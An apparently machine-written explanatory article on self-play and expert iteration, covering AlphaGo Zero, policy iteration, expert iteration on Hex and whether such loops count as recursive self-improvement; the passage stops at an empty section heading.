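# Self-play and expert iteration: whether a better policy is also a better improver

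## How a system trains on data it generates itself

In self-play and expert iteration, a machine learning system produces its own training data. A program that learns Go this way plays games against itself and trains on the record of those games. Similarly, a language model can write many answers to mathematics problems and train on those that a checker accepts. The usual alternative is to train on examples from people. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) introduced the Go program AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They avoided human games because expert data can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and because a system that copies experts may never surpass them.

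Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto describe in the introduction to *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as learning how to match actions to situations to maximise a numerical reward. A state is a situation, such as a position on the board or a half-written answer. The policy is the component that chooses what to do in a state, whether that is a move, an action or the next words. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), which gives each possible choice a probability. The reward is the score. In AlphaGo Zero it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends.

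The value of a state is the expected total reward from following a given policy from that state onward. It depends on the policy because a master may win from a position where a beginner would lose. Each training example pairs a state with a target. For a board position, the target might be the preferred move and the eventual winner. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

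Researchers report playing strength in Elo points, a scale from chess. The rating table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives a player who leads by 100 points an expected score of 0.64 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The expected score rises to 0.76 for a 200-point lead and 0.92 for a 400-point lead. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who share a pool of opponents, so a Go program's 3,000 can't be compared with a chess player's 3,000. An Elo rating also measures only how well a player plays, not how useful the player is as a source of training data.

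### One round of the loop

In each round, the current policy plays games or writes answers, and some procedure then improves on these attempts or picks out the better ones. AlphaGo Zero uses search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before each move and usually finds much stronger moves than the network would choose on its own. Silver and colleagues therefore call the search a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. The term also fits filtering a language model's answers.

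The evaluator that scores the attempts may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, an answer key, or another model that acts as judge. A system that filters its attempts has to score them before it selects which to keep. The last step is training. AlphaGo Zero's network shifts its move probabilities towards those of the search and its predictions of the winner towards the actual winner, and the updated network then plays the next round of games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say that the system improves slightly each round, which raises the quality of the games and makes the next network more accurate.

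| Step | What the loop changes | What a designer fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The policy, and with it the states that come up | The game or the set of problems; the number of attempts |
| Improvement | The policy that guides the search or feeds the filter | The search or filtering method; its computing budget |
| Evaluation | Nothing, if the evaluator is a rule book, checker or answer key | The evaluator and the scale of rewards |
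| Training | The network's parameters | The network's design; the formula for error; the size of each update |

The right-hand column describes the learning procedure, which is the set of rules for what data to collect, how to judge and select it, and how to turn it into an update. Some systems alter parts of this procedure, but the table fits the standard design.

The improvement step is the hard one to classify, because whether it has improved depends on whether we judge it by its moves or by its code. AlphaGo Zero's search runs the same code in its last round as in its first, but that code uses the network at every step, so it returns stronger moves when the network is stronger.

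### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, an older and exact method, shows why a round of training can help. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, presents it as alternating between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation computes the value of every state under the current policy. Improvement then switches each state to the action that looks best by those values, assuming the old policy will choose every action afterwards. Choosing actions this way is called acting greedily.

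The guarantee behind the method is the policy improvement theorem, which Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, credit to Howard (1960). Write v(s) for the value of state s under the old policy, and q(s, a) for the value of taking action a once in s and following the old policy from then on. Let π′ be a new policy, π′(s) its action in s, and v′(s) its value. The theorem states:

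if q(s, π′(s)) ≥ v(s) in every state s, then v′(s) ≥ v(s) in every state s.

A greedy policy always meets the condition, because the best available action is at least as good as the one the old policy took.

In a simple example, a player moves between two positions, A and B, without end, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and stays in A, while going right gives no reward and leads to B. In B, the only move gives a reward of 6 and leads back to A. The old policy always goes left in A. Its value in A is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which sums to 2, and its value in B is 6 plus half of 2, or 7. Going right once from A and then following the old policy is worth half of 7, or 3.5. This is more than 2, so the greedy policy goes right, even though going left gives a larger immediate reward.

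The new policy is worth 4 in A and 8 in B. These values are consistent, since half of 8 is 4, and 6 plus half of 4 is 8. The value in A is higher than the 3.5 from the one-step calculation because the player now goes right on every visit. The proof of the theorem works the same way. If taking one step with the new policy and then following the old one is no worse in any state than following the old one from the start, then two steps with the new policy are no worse than one, and three are no worse than two. In the limit, following the new policy at every step is no worse than following the old one. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) contains a similar proof for agents built on language models.

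A second round in the example doesn't change the policy. Under the new policy, going left in A is worth 1 plus half of 4, or 3, and going right is worth 4, so the greedy action is the one the policy already takes. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own values is optimal, and until the method reaches one, every round gives a strictly better policy. The rounds must end because a problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that pick one fixed action per state. Evaluation and greedy choice work the same way in every round, and improvement stops only because no better policy exists.

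No computer can evaluate every position in Go, let alone every possible text. *Simulation-based search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) treats expert iteration and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor for chess, shogi and Go, as approximate policy iteration. Sampled games replace the exact evaluation, and the network moves towards the improved policy only as far as its design and training allow, so the policy improvement theorem no longer guarantees a gain.

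Even a much simpler approximation is hard to analyse. Oliviers and Vinnicombe study a version that keeps a table of values and improves the policy after only partial, sampled evaluation. Whether this method reaches the best policy had been an open question for three decades. It can get stuck on a worse policy if it updates the currently preferred actions far less often than the others. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that one form of the method reaches the best policy when it updates all the actions within each state equally often. With large neural networks, the evidence for improvement has to come mostly from measurement.

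### Self-play and expert iteration

In self-play, a system supplies its own opponent or its own tasks. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains this using the usual picture of reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts and an environment responds. In a two-player game, the environment is the opponent. Self-play uses a copy of the learner as that opponent, so the opponent gets stronger as the learner does. Plaat's example of an early success is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached world-class play some thirty years ago.

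In self-play, the opponent changes as the policy improves, but the policy improvement theorem assumes a fixed environment. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a new policy can beat its predecessor and still lose to an older version, so repeatedly beating the latest opponent does not guarantee progress. Based on earlier work, Silver and colleagues expected such oscillations, or the loss of skills already learned, but AlphaGo Zero's training showed neither.

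In expert iteration, a system trains by imitating a stronger version of itself. Anthony, Tian and Barber named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They use a fast neural network as the apprentice and add search to it to build the expert, a slower but stronger player. In each round, the expert works out a good move for each position in a collection, the apprentice trains to predict those moves, and the new apprentice guides the next expert's search.

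Progress in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, which limits what the apprentice can gain by copying, and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. If search doesn't improve on the apprentice's own play, the apprentice has nothing left to learn by imitation, much as policy iteration ends when the policy already takes the greedy action.

A system can combine self-play with expert iteration. Anthony and colleagues collect positions from games that the apprentice plays against itself, then train the apprentice to copy the expert's moves in those positions. AlphaGo Zero also combines the two, but it uses search to pick the moves in the self-play games as well. Each method also works alone. The original AlphaGo improved one of its networks through self-play by reinforcing its choices according to the results of games, with no stronger player to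 copy. A language model that trains on its own verified answers to a fixed list of problems does a form of expert iteration without an opponent, with sampling and filtering many answers in place of search.

### Why imitating oneself gives no gain

Suppose that a question has one right and one wrong answer, that a model gives the right one 60% of the time, and that its developers train a successor on its raw answers, right and wrong alike. Training favours a successor that assigns high probability to the answers in the data. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, split the expected error of such training into two parts:

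expected error = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

Q is the old model's distribution of answers and R is the successor's. H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable the old answers are, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is a copy of the old model and is also right 60% of the time.

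In this example, the copy has an error of 0.97 bits per answer. A successor that was right 90% of the time would be the better model, but its error would be higher, at 1.42 bits, because it would give too little probability to the wrong answers that make up 40% of the data. Training it on the unfiltered output would lower its accuracy toward 60%.

With finite samples, the successor drifts away from its predecessor but does not improve on average. Zenil and colleagues work out a simple case in which the frequencies in a sample of N answers become the next model's probabilities. If diversity is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, each round removes an average of 1/N of it, or 1% for samples of 100. Eventually only one answer survives. If the first model is right 60% of the time, the surviving answer is right with probability 0.6, so expected accuracy is unchanged. Neural networks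 do not copy frequencies this exactly, and Zenil and colleagues do not present the result as a law about them.

If the developers discard the wrong answers before training, the model that best fits the remaining answers always gets this question right. The training formula is the same as before, and the whole gain comes from the checker identifying the wrong answers. The system needs some such source of correction, but it doesn't have to involve people or new data from the world. Zenil and colleagues point out that in self-play, a system can generate practically all of its games itself while the rules and the condition for winning stay outside the policy.

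Extra computation can also help. The rules of Go determine which moves win, but a network cannot work this out in a single pass, so search uses more computing time to find some of the answer. It is less clear that a model improves when it judges its own attempts, because a rising score may only mean that the attempts match its own judgments more closely.

If the system has a source of correction, a round of training can produce a better policy, which then generates the data for the next round. Does this make the system better at improving, or does it only improve the outputs of a learning procedure fixed by its designers?

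## What counts as improving the improver

Whether a better policy is also a better improver depends on what "improver" covers. In the broad sense, the improver is everything that produces the next improvement, including the current policy when it generates training data. AlphaGo Zero's network counts, because the next network trains on its games. In the narrow sense, the improver is whatever revises the learning procedure itself, which for AlphaGo Zero was the DeepMind team that wrote and adjusted the code.

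Writers on AI call it recursive self-improvement when a system gets better at improving itself. The main definitions are older than AlphaGo Zero, and they differ on whether the term fits a loop whose policy improves while its training code stays the same.

### Definitions from Good to Chalmers

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning: if people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. This reasoning requires skill at design to grow. AlphaGo Zero only chooses moves, and code written by people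 uses its games to train a successor, so by Good's standard, getting better at Go does not make it a better improver.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is a single program that can rewrite itself. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes initial code that contains axioms about the hardware, the code itself and the goal, along with a proof searcher, which works systematically through possible proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite when the searcher finds a proof that the rewrite would serve the goal better and that making it now is better than searching longer for a different one. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, and according to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the best rewrite might even destroy the proof searcher.

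AlphaGo Zero falls short of this standard because its training can change only the network's parameters, not the search method or the loss function, and because it doesn't prove that a change is an improvement before making it. Later work has mostly abandoned proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical systems test their changes on benchmarks or rely on statistical estimates instead.

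*Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, divides optimisation into levels. The metacognitive level is whatever builds a mind, such as natural selection for people or a programmer for a chess program. The object level is the problem that the mind works on. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI uses X for its own memories and can install the new algorithm in itself, the object level and the metacognitive level become the same.

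Yudkowsky distinguishes a mind that rewrites itself from human progress in general, because "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." Self-play lies somewhere between the two. A network that plays better Go helps train the next one, but its improvement is in playing Go and does not make the training method any better.

Yudkowsky describes the effect of recursion on growth as a change from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y). In the first equation, the level of progress y depends only on the time t. In the second, the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. An investor who spends the interest on a bond collects the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it gets exponential growth. Yudkowsky doubts that equations like these can describe a self-improving AI, and gives two cases in which recursion and acceleration come apart:

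- An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code. It then runs perhaps 50% faster, but it still applies the same optimisations, so a second pass gains nothing.
- Human science accelerated while the human brain stayed more or less the same.

In the comments on a follow-up essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean either accelerating growth or a loop of factors that each encourage the next, and that such loops need not accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system. One could test whether faster chips drive the chip maker Intel's progress by asking how much that progress would change if Intel had far less computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that ten-year-old computers would hardly slow the company down, while a former Intel employee thought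 that the time to design a chip would grow almost in proportion. The same test can apply to a training loop, by removing the improved component and measuring how much progress slows.

Chalmers calls a method for building AI extendible if it is easy to improve and improving it produces more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible. Machine learning probably is, because people can improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. More rounds of self-play extend the process but don't change the algorithm, so a method can be extendible even if nothing in the loop revises it.

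The later part of Chalmers's argument also needs the assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also states this assumption for any capacity G. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can create. Then G is self-amplifying from x onward if G′(x) is greater than G(x) and, among x's successors, a rise in G always brings at least a proportionate rise in G′.

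A loop with fixed training code could meet this condition. If every network can train a successor 2.5 times as strong as itself on some scale, then a network twice as strong as another can train a successor twice as strong as the other's, and playing strength is self-amplifying. But it is debatable whether a network that supplies games to a training program "creates" its successor. Chalmers sets evolution aside because it creates new systems too indirectly, and the same objection could apply to self-play.

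### From definitions to experiments

More recent papers put the distinction into formulas. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, first describe the usual design, in which a fixed learning algorithm M updates the policy π:

πₜ₊₁ = M(πₜ, rₜ).

Here rₜ is the score of the policy in round t. In a self-referential design, the algorithm takes itself as an input and returns a new version of itself along with the new policy:

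(πₜ₊₁, Mₜ₊₁) = Mₜ(πₜ, Mₜ, rₜ, goal).

AlphaGo Zero fits the first equation, with M as the whole cycle of self-play, search and training. But M can produce better results in later rounds without changing, because the policy is one of its inputs. If the network from round 10 generates the training games instead of the one from round 2, the same M may turn the same beginner into a stronger player.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the policy, the choices that govern how it learns, and the mechanism that revises those choices. Its example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might add an instruction to its prompt to run the tests first, which changes the policy. It might change the rule that selects its training examples, so that more of them show such mistakes being corrected. Or it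 might change how it revises such rules, from a direct adjustment based on failure counts to a search over several candidate rules.

Pu and colleagues require this last kind of change for recursive self-improvement, so standard reinforcement learning does not qualify. But they classify components by function, and allow one component to have several. Their learning choices include how to acquire data and where training starts. In self-play the network affects both, because its moves determine which positions enter the data and the next update starts from its parameters.

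*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines each claim about improvement by the experiment that would establish it. The paper is about robots, but its definitions fit any learner. L is the learner, and J(L) is its score on a test outside the training loop. The learning procedure is P = (c, e, d, u), where c is the method for choosing what experience to collect, e for evaluating the outcomes, d for selecting the training data and u for applying the update. P(L) is the learner produced by training L with P on a fixed budget.

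The improver, I, proposes or selects revisions of P. Suppose a robot arm keeps missing the same grasp. The rule that decides which failed grasps need correcting is part of P, and the improver is the person, fixed program or learned component that changes that rule.

In the comparisons below, L₀ is a beginner and A is anything kept from earlier training, such as data or a network. Each comparison uses matched learners, which have the same starting point, budget and test, and differ only in the component under study.

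| Claim | Comparison | What it would mean in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural improvement | J(L′) > J(L) | The new network scores higher against the same opponents |
| Later-learning benefit | J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)) | A beginner learns more with an earlier network's games |
| Procedure improvement | J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)) | A beginner learns more under a revised training method |
| Recursion, first link (R1) | Improver with and without what it learned | An automated designer of training methods designs better ones after earlier repairs |
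| Recursion, second link (R2) | Self-revision with and without what it learned | The designer uses what it learned to make itself a better designer |

Evidence for one claim does not establish the claims below it. For example, a stronger network may not produce better training data. Luo and colleagues point out that two robots with similar success at a task can produce training data of very different value.

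### The two links of recursion

Both links concern an improver that learns from its own repairs. Let K₀ be its knowledge before a series of repairs and K₁ its knowledge afterwards, and write I[K] for the improver with knowledge K. F is a record of new failures, which played no part in anything the improver has learned, and I[K](F) is the procedure that the improver devises in response. The score J of a procedure is the score of the beginner it trains. The first link is

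R1: J(I[K₁](F)) > J(I[K₀](F)).

This means that the improver devises better procedures with the knowledge from earlier repairs than without it. The second link is about the improver's revision of itself. Write ρ[K](I, H) for the new improver that results when I revises itself using a set of repair histories H and knowledge K. Then

R2: J(ρ[K₁](I[K₁], H)(F)) > max{ J(I[K₁](F)), J(ρ[K₀](I[K₁], H)(F)) }.

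The left side is the score of the procedures that the new improver produces. It must beat both scores in the brackets. One is the score for the parent, which is the improver before the revision. The other is the score for a revision made from the same parent and the same histories, but without the acquired knowledge.

Suppose beginners reach 50% on the test under procedures from I[K₀] and 60% under procedures from I[K₁], so R1 holds. The improver then revises itself, and beginners reach 66% if it could use its acquired knowledge during the revision and 63% if it could not. R2 holds because 66% is higher than both 60% and 63%. If both revisions had led to 66%, R2 would fail because the acquired knowledge would have made no difference, even though the improver would still have become better. R2 would also fail if the revision changed nothing, since the new improver would be no better than the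 old one.

The comparison with K₀ is a frozen-knowledge control, which keeps the improver and withholds only what it has learned. A fixed-improver control keeps the initial improver while the rest of the system keeps improving. If the full system outperforms this control, revising the improver helped, but the result does not show which piece of knowledge was responsible. Researchers have run such controls on some software agents, but none of the robot studies that Luo and colleagues review isolates a gain from recursion.

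Knowledge is easy to withhold when it is stored in notes, a prompt or code. Luo and colleagues say that the control for R2 would need its own design when the knowledge is stored in a network's weights. This matters for self-play because nearly everything a self-play system learns goes into its weights.

### Three questions to ask of any loop

Three questions follow from these definitions. The first, the teaching question, is whether a later round's system teaches matched learners better than an earlier round's. In Go, researchers could answer this by training two identical beginners for the same number of steps, one on games from the round 2 network and the other on games from the round 10 network, and then testing both against the same opponents. This question concerns the improver in the broad sense. Playing strength alone does not answer it, because a very strong network might repeat a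 few openings so often that a beginner trained on its games would see few others.

The procedure question is whether the loop has changed any part of its own learning procedure. Answering it requires comparing c, e, d and u before and after, and finding out who or what made any change. If an engineer reduces the size of the updates halfway through training, the procedure has changed, but the loop didn't change it. Even when the loop makes the change, the improver in the narrow sense may be no better than before. A fixed search program can find one good training rule after another without becoming a better search program, which is why Luo and colleagues test for procedure improvement and R1 separately.

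The rate question is whether the gain per round from equal resources rises, holds steady or shrinks. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats a version of this question, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, as the key issue for Good's thesis. The rate question is easy to confuse with the procedure question. According to the LessWrong entry *Recursive Self Improvement*, for instance, if a system can improve its ability to improve itself, each step will bring exponentially more improvement than the last.

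### One fixed rule, three rates of progress

A simple model of expert iteration shows why the rate question needs its own answer. Let a(k) be the apprentice's Elo rating after k rounds. Let g(a) be the number of points that search adds to an apprentice rated a, and let r be the share of this lead that the next apprentice absorbs in training. Then

a(k+1) = a(k) + r·g(a(k)).

Suppose the first apprentice is rated 1000, search adds 200 points, and r is 0.8. The first expert plays at 1200, and training on its moves raises the apprentice by 160 points to 1160. Later ratings depend on how the search gain changes as the apprentice gets stronger.

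| Round | Search gain stays at 200 | Search gain halves each round | Search gain grows by a quarter each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 1160 | 1160 | 1160 |
| 2 | 1320 | 1240 | 1360 |
| 3 | 1480 | 1280 | 1610 |
| 4 | 1640 | 1300 | 1923 |
| 5 | 1800 | 1310 | 2313 |
| 10 | 2600 | 1320 | 6320 |

The training code can be identical in all three columns. In each one, the search gain is a fixed function of the apprentice's current rating:

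- constant gain: g(a) = 200
- halving gain: g(a) = 0.625 × (1320 − a)
- growing gain: g(a) = 0.3125 × (a − 360)

The functions differ because games differ in how much looking ahead helps a player of a given strength. The gain from search might shrink as a player improves, because a stronger player leaves fewer mistakes for search to correct. It might grow for a while if better judgement of positions makes deeper search more reliable. It cannot grow forever in a game like Go, where no player can do better than perfect play.

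So acceleration does not show that a loop has changed its procedure, and a changed procedure does not have to bring acceleration. Suppose the loop in the halving column revises its training method after round 2 and raises r from 0.8 to 0.9. Round 3 then adds 45 points instead of 40, which is still much less than the 80 points of round 2.

Zhang and colleagues describe a classification by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, in which a system that improves within a fixed algorithmic framework inevitably meets diminishing returns. The growing column shows that a fixed framework does not guarantee diminishing returns over any particular stretch of training. Chalmers considers them possible even for machines that design machines, with a 10% gain in intelligence leading to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain. The halving column follows this pattern, which does not depend on whether the code is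 fixed.

The answer to the rate question also depends on the scale. Chalmers notes that an argument for an intelligence explosion that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. In the constant column, each round adds 160 Elo points, so progress is linear in Elo. But each 160-point gain multiplies the odds of winning against the original apprentice by about 2.5, so after five rounds the lead is 800 points and the odds are about 100 to 1. Measured in odds, the same progress is exponential and meets Chalmers's condition for a self-amplifying capacity.

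The model also shows what a fixed-improver control would measure in self-play, if "improver" is meant in the broad sense. Suppose the first expert, rated 1200, supplies the data in every round, and the apprentice closes 80% of the remaining gap each time. The apprentice's ratings after the first three rounds are 1160, 1192 and 1198, and it never passes 1200. With an updated expert and a constant search gain, it reaches 1480 by the third round. Both runs use the same search and training method, and the 282-point difference comes from using the improved policy to produce the next round's data.

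### Whether self-play is recursive self-improvement

Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" loosely enough to include training under a fixed procedure. Yin and colleagues, despite their two equations, list work that fine-tunes language models to correct their own mistakes as research on recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy classifies improvement within a fixed framework as the weak form of recursive self-improvement, and the strong form requires the improvement mechanism itself to get better. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current self-improving language models in the weak class.

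Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where people do almost all of the work or the gains soon fade. But it is about systems that get better at AI research, so it fits language models better than Go programs. Self-play became part of the argument in 2017, when Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero implied for the speed of AI progress.

Luo and colleagues take the narrower view and name expert iteration as an example. Each round improves behaviour and generates data that helps the next learner, but the recipe for producing, filtering and training on that data stays fixed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) base their distinction on the evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery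 of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. They find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind. AlphaGo Zero is also bounded, because the rules of Go decide who wins.

These two narrower definitions can disagree. An agent that learns to write better training code, scored by a fixed set of tests, might satisfy both R1 and R2, which require a protected test. Chen and colleagues' definition of open-ended improvement excludes the same agent because the tests are a fixed anchor. An agent can therefore become a better improver under a fixed evaluator, and the fixed evaluator may be what makes the improvement measurable.

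The best argument for counting self-play as improving the improver is that trained weights are a kind of program, which a computer follows much as it follows lines of code. AlphaGo Zero's search uses them to decide which continuations to examine. If a programmer replaced a handwritten rule for choosing continuations with a better one, anyone would say that the search had improved. Training makes the same kind of change by adjusting numbers. On this view, the distinction between fixed code and changing weights reflects how engineers store the program, and self-play does improve the improver.

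The usual reply is that every learner changes its weights. When a network learns to label a fixed set of photographs, each update depends on the current weights, because they determine the errors the update corrects. If changing the weights is enough to change the improver, all iterated training is recursive self-improvement and the term no longer distinguishes anything.

Changed weights are not enough, as the reply says, but the two cases differ. The photographs and their labels stay the same as the network improves, so a beginner that trains on them gains nothing from its predecessor's progress. In self-play, the predecessor's progress changes the data, and we can detect this with the teaching question. The broad sense of "improver" therefore excludes ordinary training on a fixed dataset, but it still covers a great deal, including any reinforcement learner whose policy affects what it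 experiences. For example, a robot that has learned to stand can collect data about walking that it could not collect while lying on the floor.

Luo and colleagues' definitions also leave some room for the weights argument. Their procedure includes c, the part that chooses what experience to collect, and a self-play network does some of that choosing whenever it picks a move. If the network counts as part of c, a better network that teaches beginners better is a procedure improvement. If it counts as something kept from earlier training, the same result from the same experiment is only a later-learning benefit, which is how they classify expert iteration.

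Luo and colleagues accept that a change in weights can improve the improver. Some networks learn to adapt to new tasks through their internal activity alone, and the weights of those networks contain part of a learning procedure. An improver could also satisfy R1 if a fixed recipe fine-tuned it on records of its own repairs. Their test is whether the component that revises the learning procedure changes as a result of earlier revisions, even if some outer rule stays fixed.

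The disagreement is then about what the weights do. The outputs of AlphaGo Zero's network can steer the search and change the training data, but they cannot change the loss function, the step size or the number of games per round. A language model can output new problems, judgements of answers or training code. If the training loop uses these outputs to run or revise training, an ordinary weight update can change parts of the learning procedure that the outputs of AlphaGo Zero's network cannot affect.

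## Expert iteration in the board game Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber developed expert iteration on Hex, a game where two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite edges. A finished chain blocks the opponent's, and there are no draws.

Anthony and colleagues trained their player on a 9×9 board. Their expert changes every round, and several of their measurements give evidence about how much that change adds. AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, uses a version of the same algorithm.

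### The algorithm

The expert is based on Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by simulating many continuations from it. The program records how often it has tried each move and how well the move did on average. It gives more simulations to moves that have done well or that it has hardly tried, then plays the move it has tried most. The basic version of this search needs only the rules of the game.

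Algorithm 1 in the paper begins with an initial apprentice and an expert built from it. Each round then has four steps:

1. Sample positions. The current apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from these games.
2. Search them. The current expert analyses each position and produces a target, such as its chosen move.
3. Train the apprentice. A new apprentice learns to predict the targets.
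4. Rebuild the expert. The same search code now takes its advice from the new apprentice.

The advice enters the search as a bonus. *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, the team's blog post about the work, gives the bonus for move a in position s as

w · π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the apprentice gives the move, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and w is a weight that the researchers chose. Moves that the apprentice favours therefore get simulations early. After 99 visits the bonus is a hundredth of its original size, and the results of the simulations matter far more. This lets the search overrule the apprentice, and the next apprentice can learn from the corrections.

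In the simplest version, the program discards its data after every round. The online versions keep some or all of it. One of them keeps everything but includes exponentially more data from recent experts, whose play is strongest.

### What sets the speed of learning

According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast the apprentice improves depends on the expert's lead over it and on how much of that lead the new apprentice recovers. These are the search gain g and the share r in the simple model from the previous section.

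Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, prove a related result for a general scheme that includes expert iteration. If each update keeps the policies close to the current apprentice, then

gain per round ≥ expert's lead + apprentice's improvement on the expert − penalty for the size of the update.

The middle term is needed because the apprentice can outperform its expert. In this scheme, the apprentice is trained to choose the action that would turn out best if the expert took over afterwards, and that action can be better than the expert's own choice. If the apprentice copies the expert perfectly, it only equals the expert, so the term is zero and the round's gain comes entirely from the expert's lead.

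A weak search can play worse than the policy it is supposed to improve. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests on a 13×13 Hex board with two kinds of player, one guided by a neural network and one by a heuristic, a programmed rule for judging moves. With 100 simulations per move, the network with search won 91% of games against the network alone, but the heuristic with search won only 11.5% against the heuristic alone. The heuristic player needed 800 simulations per move to win more than half. These figures come from a single training run.

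A stronger search also takes longer, so it can label fewer positions in the same time. A weaker, faster expert may therefore improve the policy more per hour, even though each round improves it less.

### Learning from the whole search

The obvious target for the apprentice is the expert's chosen move. Anthony and colleagues found a better one in the search's visit counts, which they call the tree-policy target. It gives each move a share of the probability equal to its share of the simulations:

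target probability of a in s = n(s, a) / n(s),

where n(s) is the total number of simulations from the position. The apprentice trains to minimise

loss = −Σₐ [n(s, a) / n(s)] · log π(a|s).

Suppose the search tries move A 480 times, B 450 times, C 60 times and D 10 times. It chooses A, but the counts show that B is nearly as good and D is poor. Two apprentices both give A a probability of 0.10, but one gives 0.88 to B and the other gives 0.88 to D, with 0.01 on each remaining move. If the target is only the chosen move, both have a loss of 2.30, using natural logarithms. With the tree-policy target, the apprentice that prefers B has a loss of 1.49 and the one that prefers D has a loss of 3.46.

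The apprentice can therefore concentrate on decisions where a mistake would badly hurt its chances of winning. The ranking of the other moves also matters in later rounds, because the next search uses the apprentice's probabilities for all of them. In Hex, a network trained on tree-policy targets was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger than one trained on chosen moves. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) also keeps some of the continuations that the search examined, so that the training data shows what the moves lead to.

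### A fixed expert for comparison

If the expert in the online version never changes, the algorithm reduces to DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method for imitating a fixed expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) designed it, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, to address a problem with ordinary imitation. A learner trained only on the expert's own games has no examples to follow after a mistake takes it to a state the expert would never reach. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reaches, and the next learner trains on all the data so far.

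Ross and colleagues measure the benefit as a bound on the learner's extra cost compared with the expert. For a task of T steps, where each step has a cost of at most 1 and the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε, ordinary imitation can add up to T²ε to the total cost. DAgger's corresponding term is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With 40 steps, a 1% error rate and u equal to 1, these terms are 16 and 0.4, though DAgger's bound also has a constant term. Both bounds are relative to the expert, so neither guarantees that the learner will outperform it.

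In the first stage of the Hex work, a network trained to imitate a fixed expert, plain search, won 87 of 162 games against that search, or 54%. Two equal players would produce a result at least this uneven in more than a third of such matches, so the network had matched its expert but was not clearly stronger.

Anthony and colleagues then put this network inside the search. The combined player won 97% of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. The network made the search about half as fast, but the extra time probably explains little of the gain, because plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original plain search. By the usual Elo formula, 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 points and 56% to about 40.

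A network that was no stronger than plain search made the search much stronger. Plain search starts from scratch in every position, whereas the network has generalised from many earlier searches and can suggest good moves immediately. The search can then use its simulations to check and improve those suggestions.

This is good evidence that the improved policy makes a better expert. It's less direct evidence that an apprentice learns more from that expert, because the 97% measures only how well the expert plays. Anthony and colleagues did find that later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. Imitating one of those early experts might have produced an apprentice about as strong as the expert, as in the first stage, but there is no particular reason to expect the apprentice to beat it comfortably.

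### Better and worse experts

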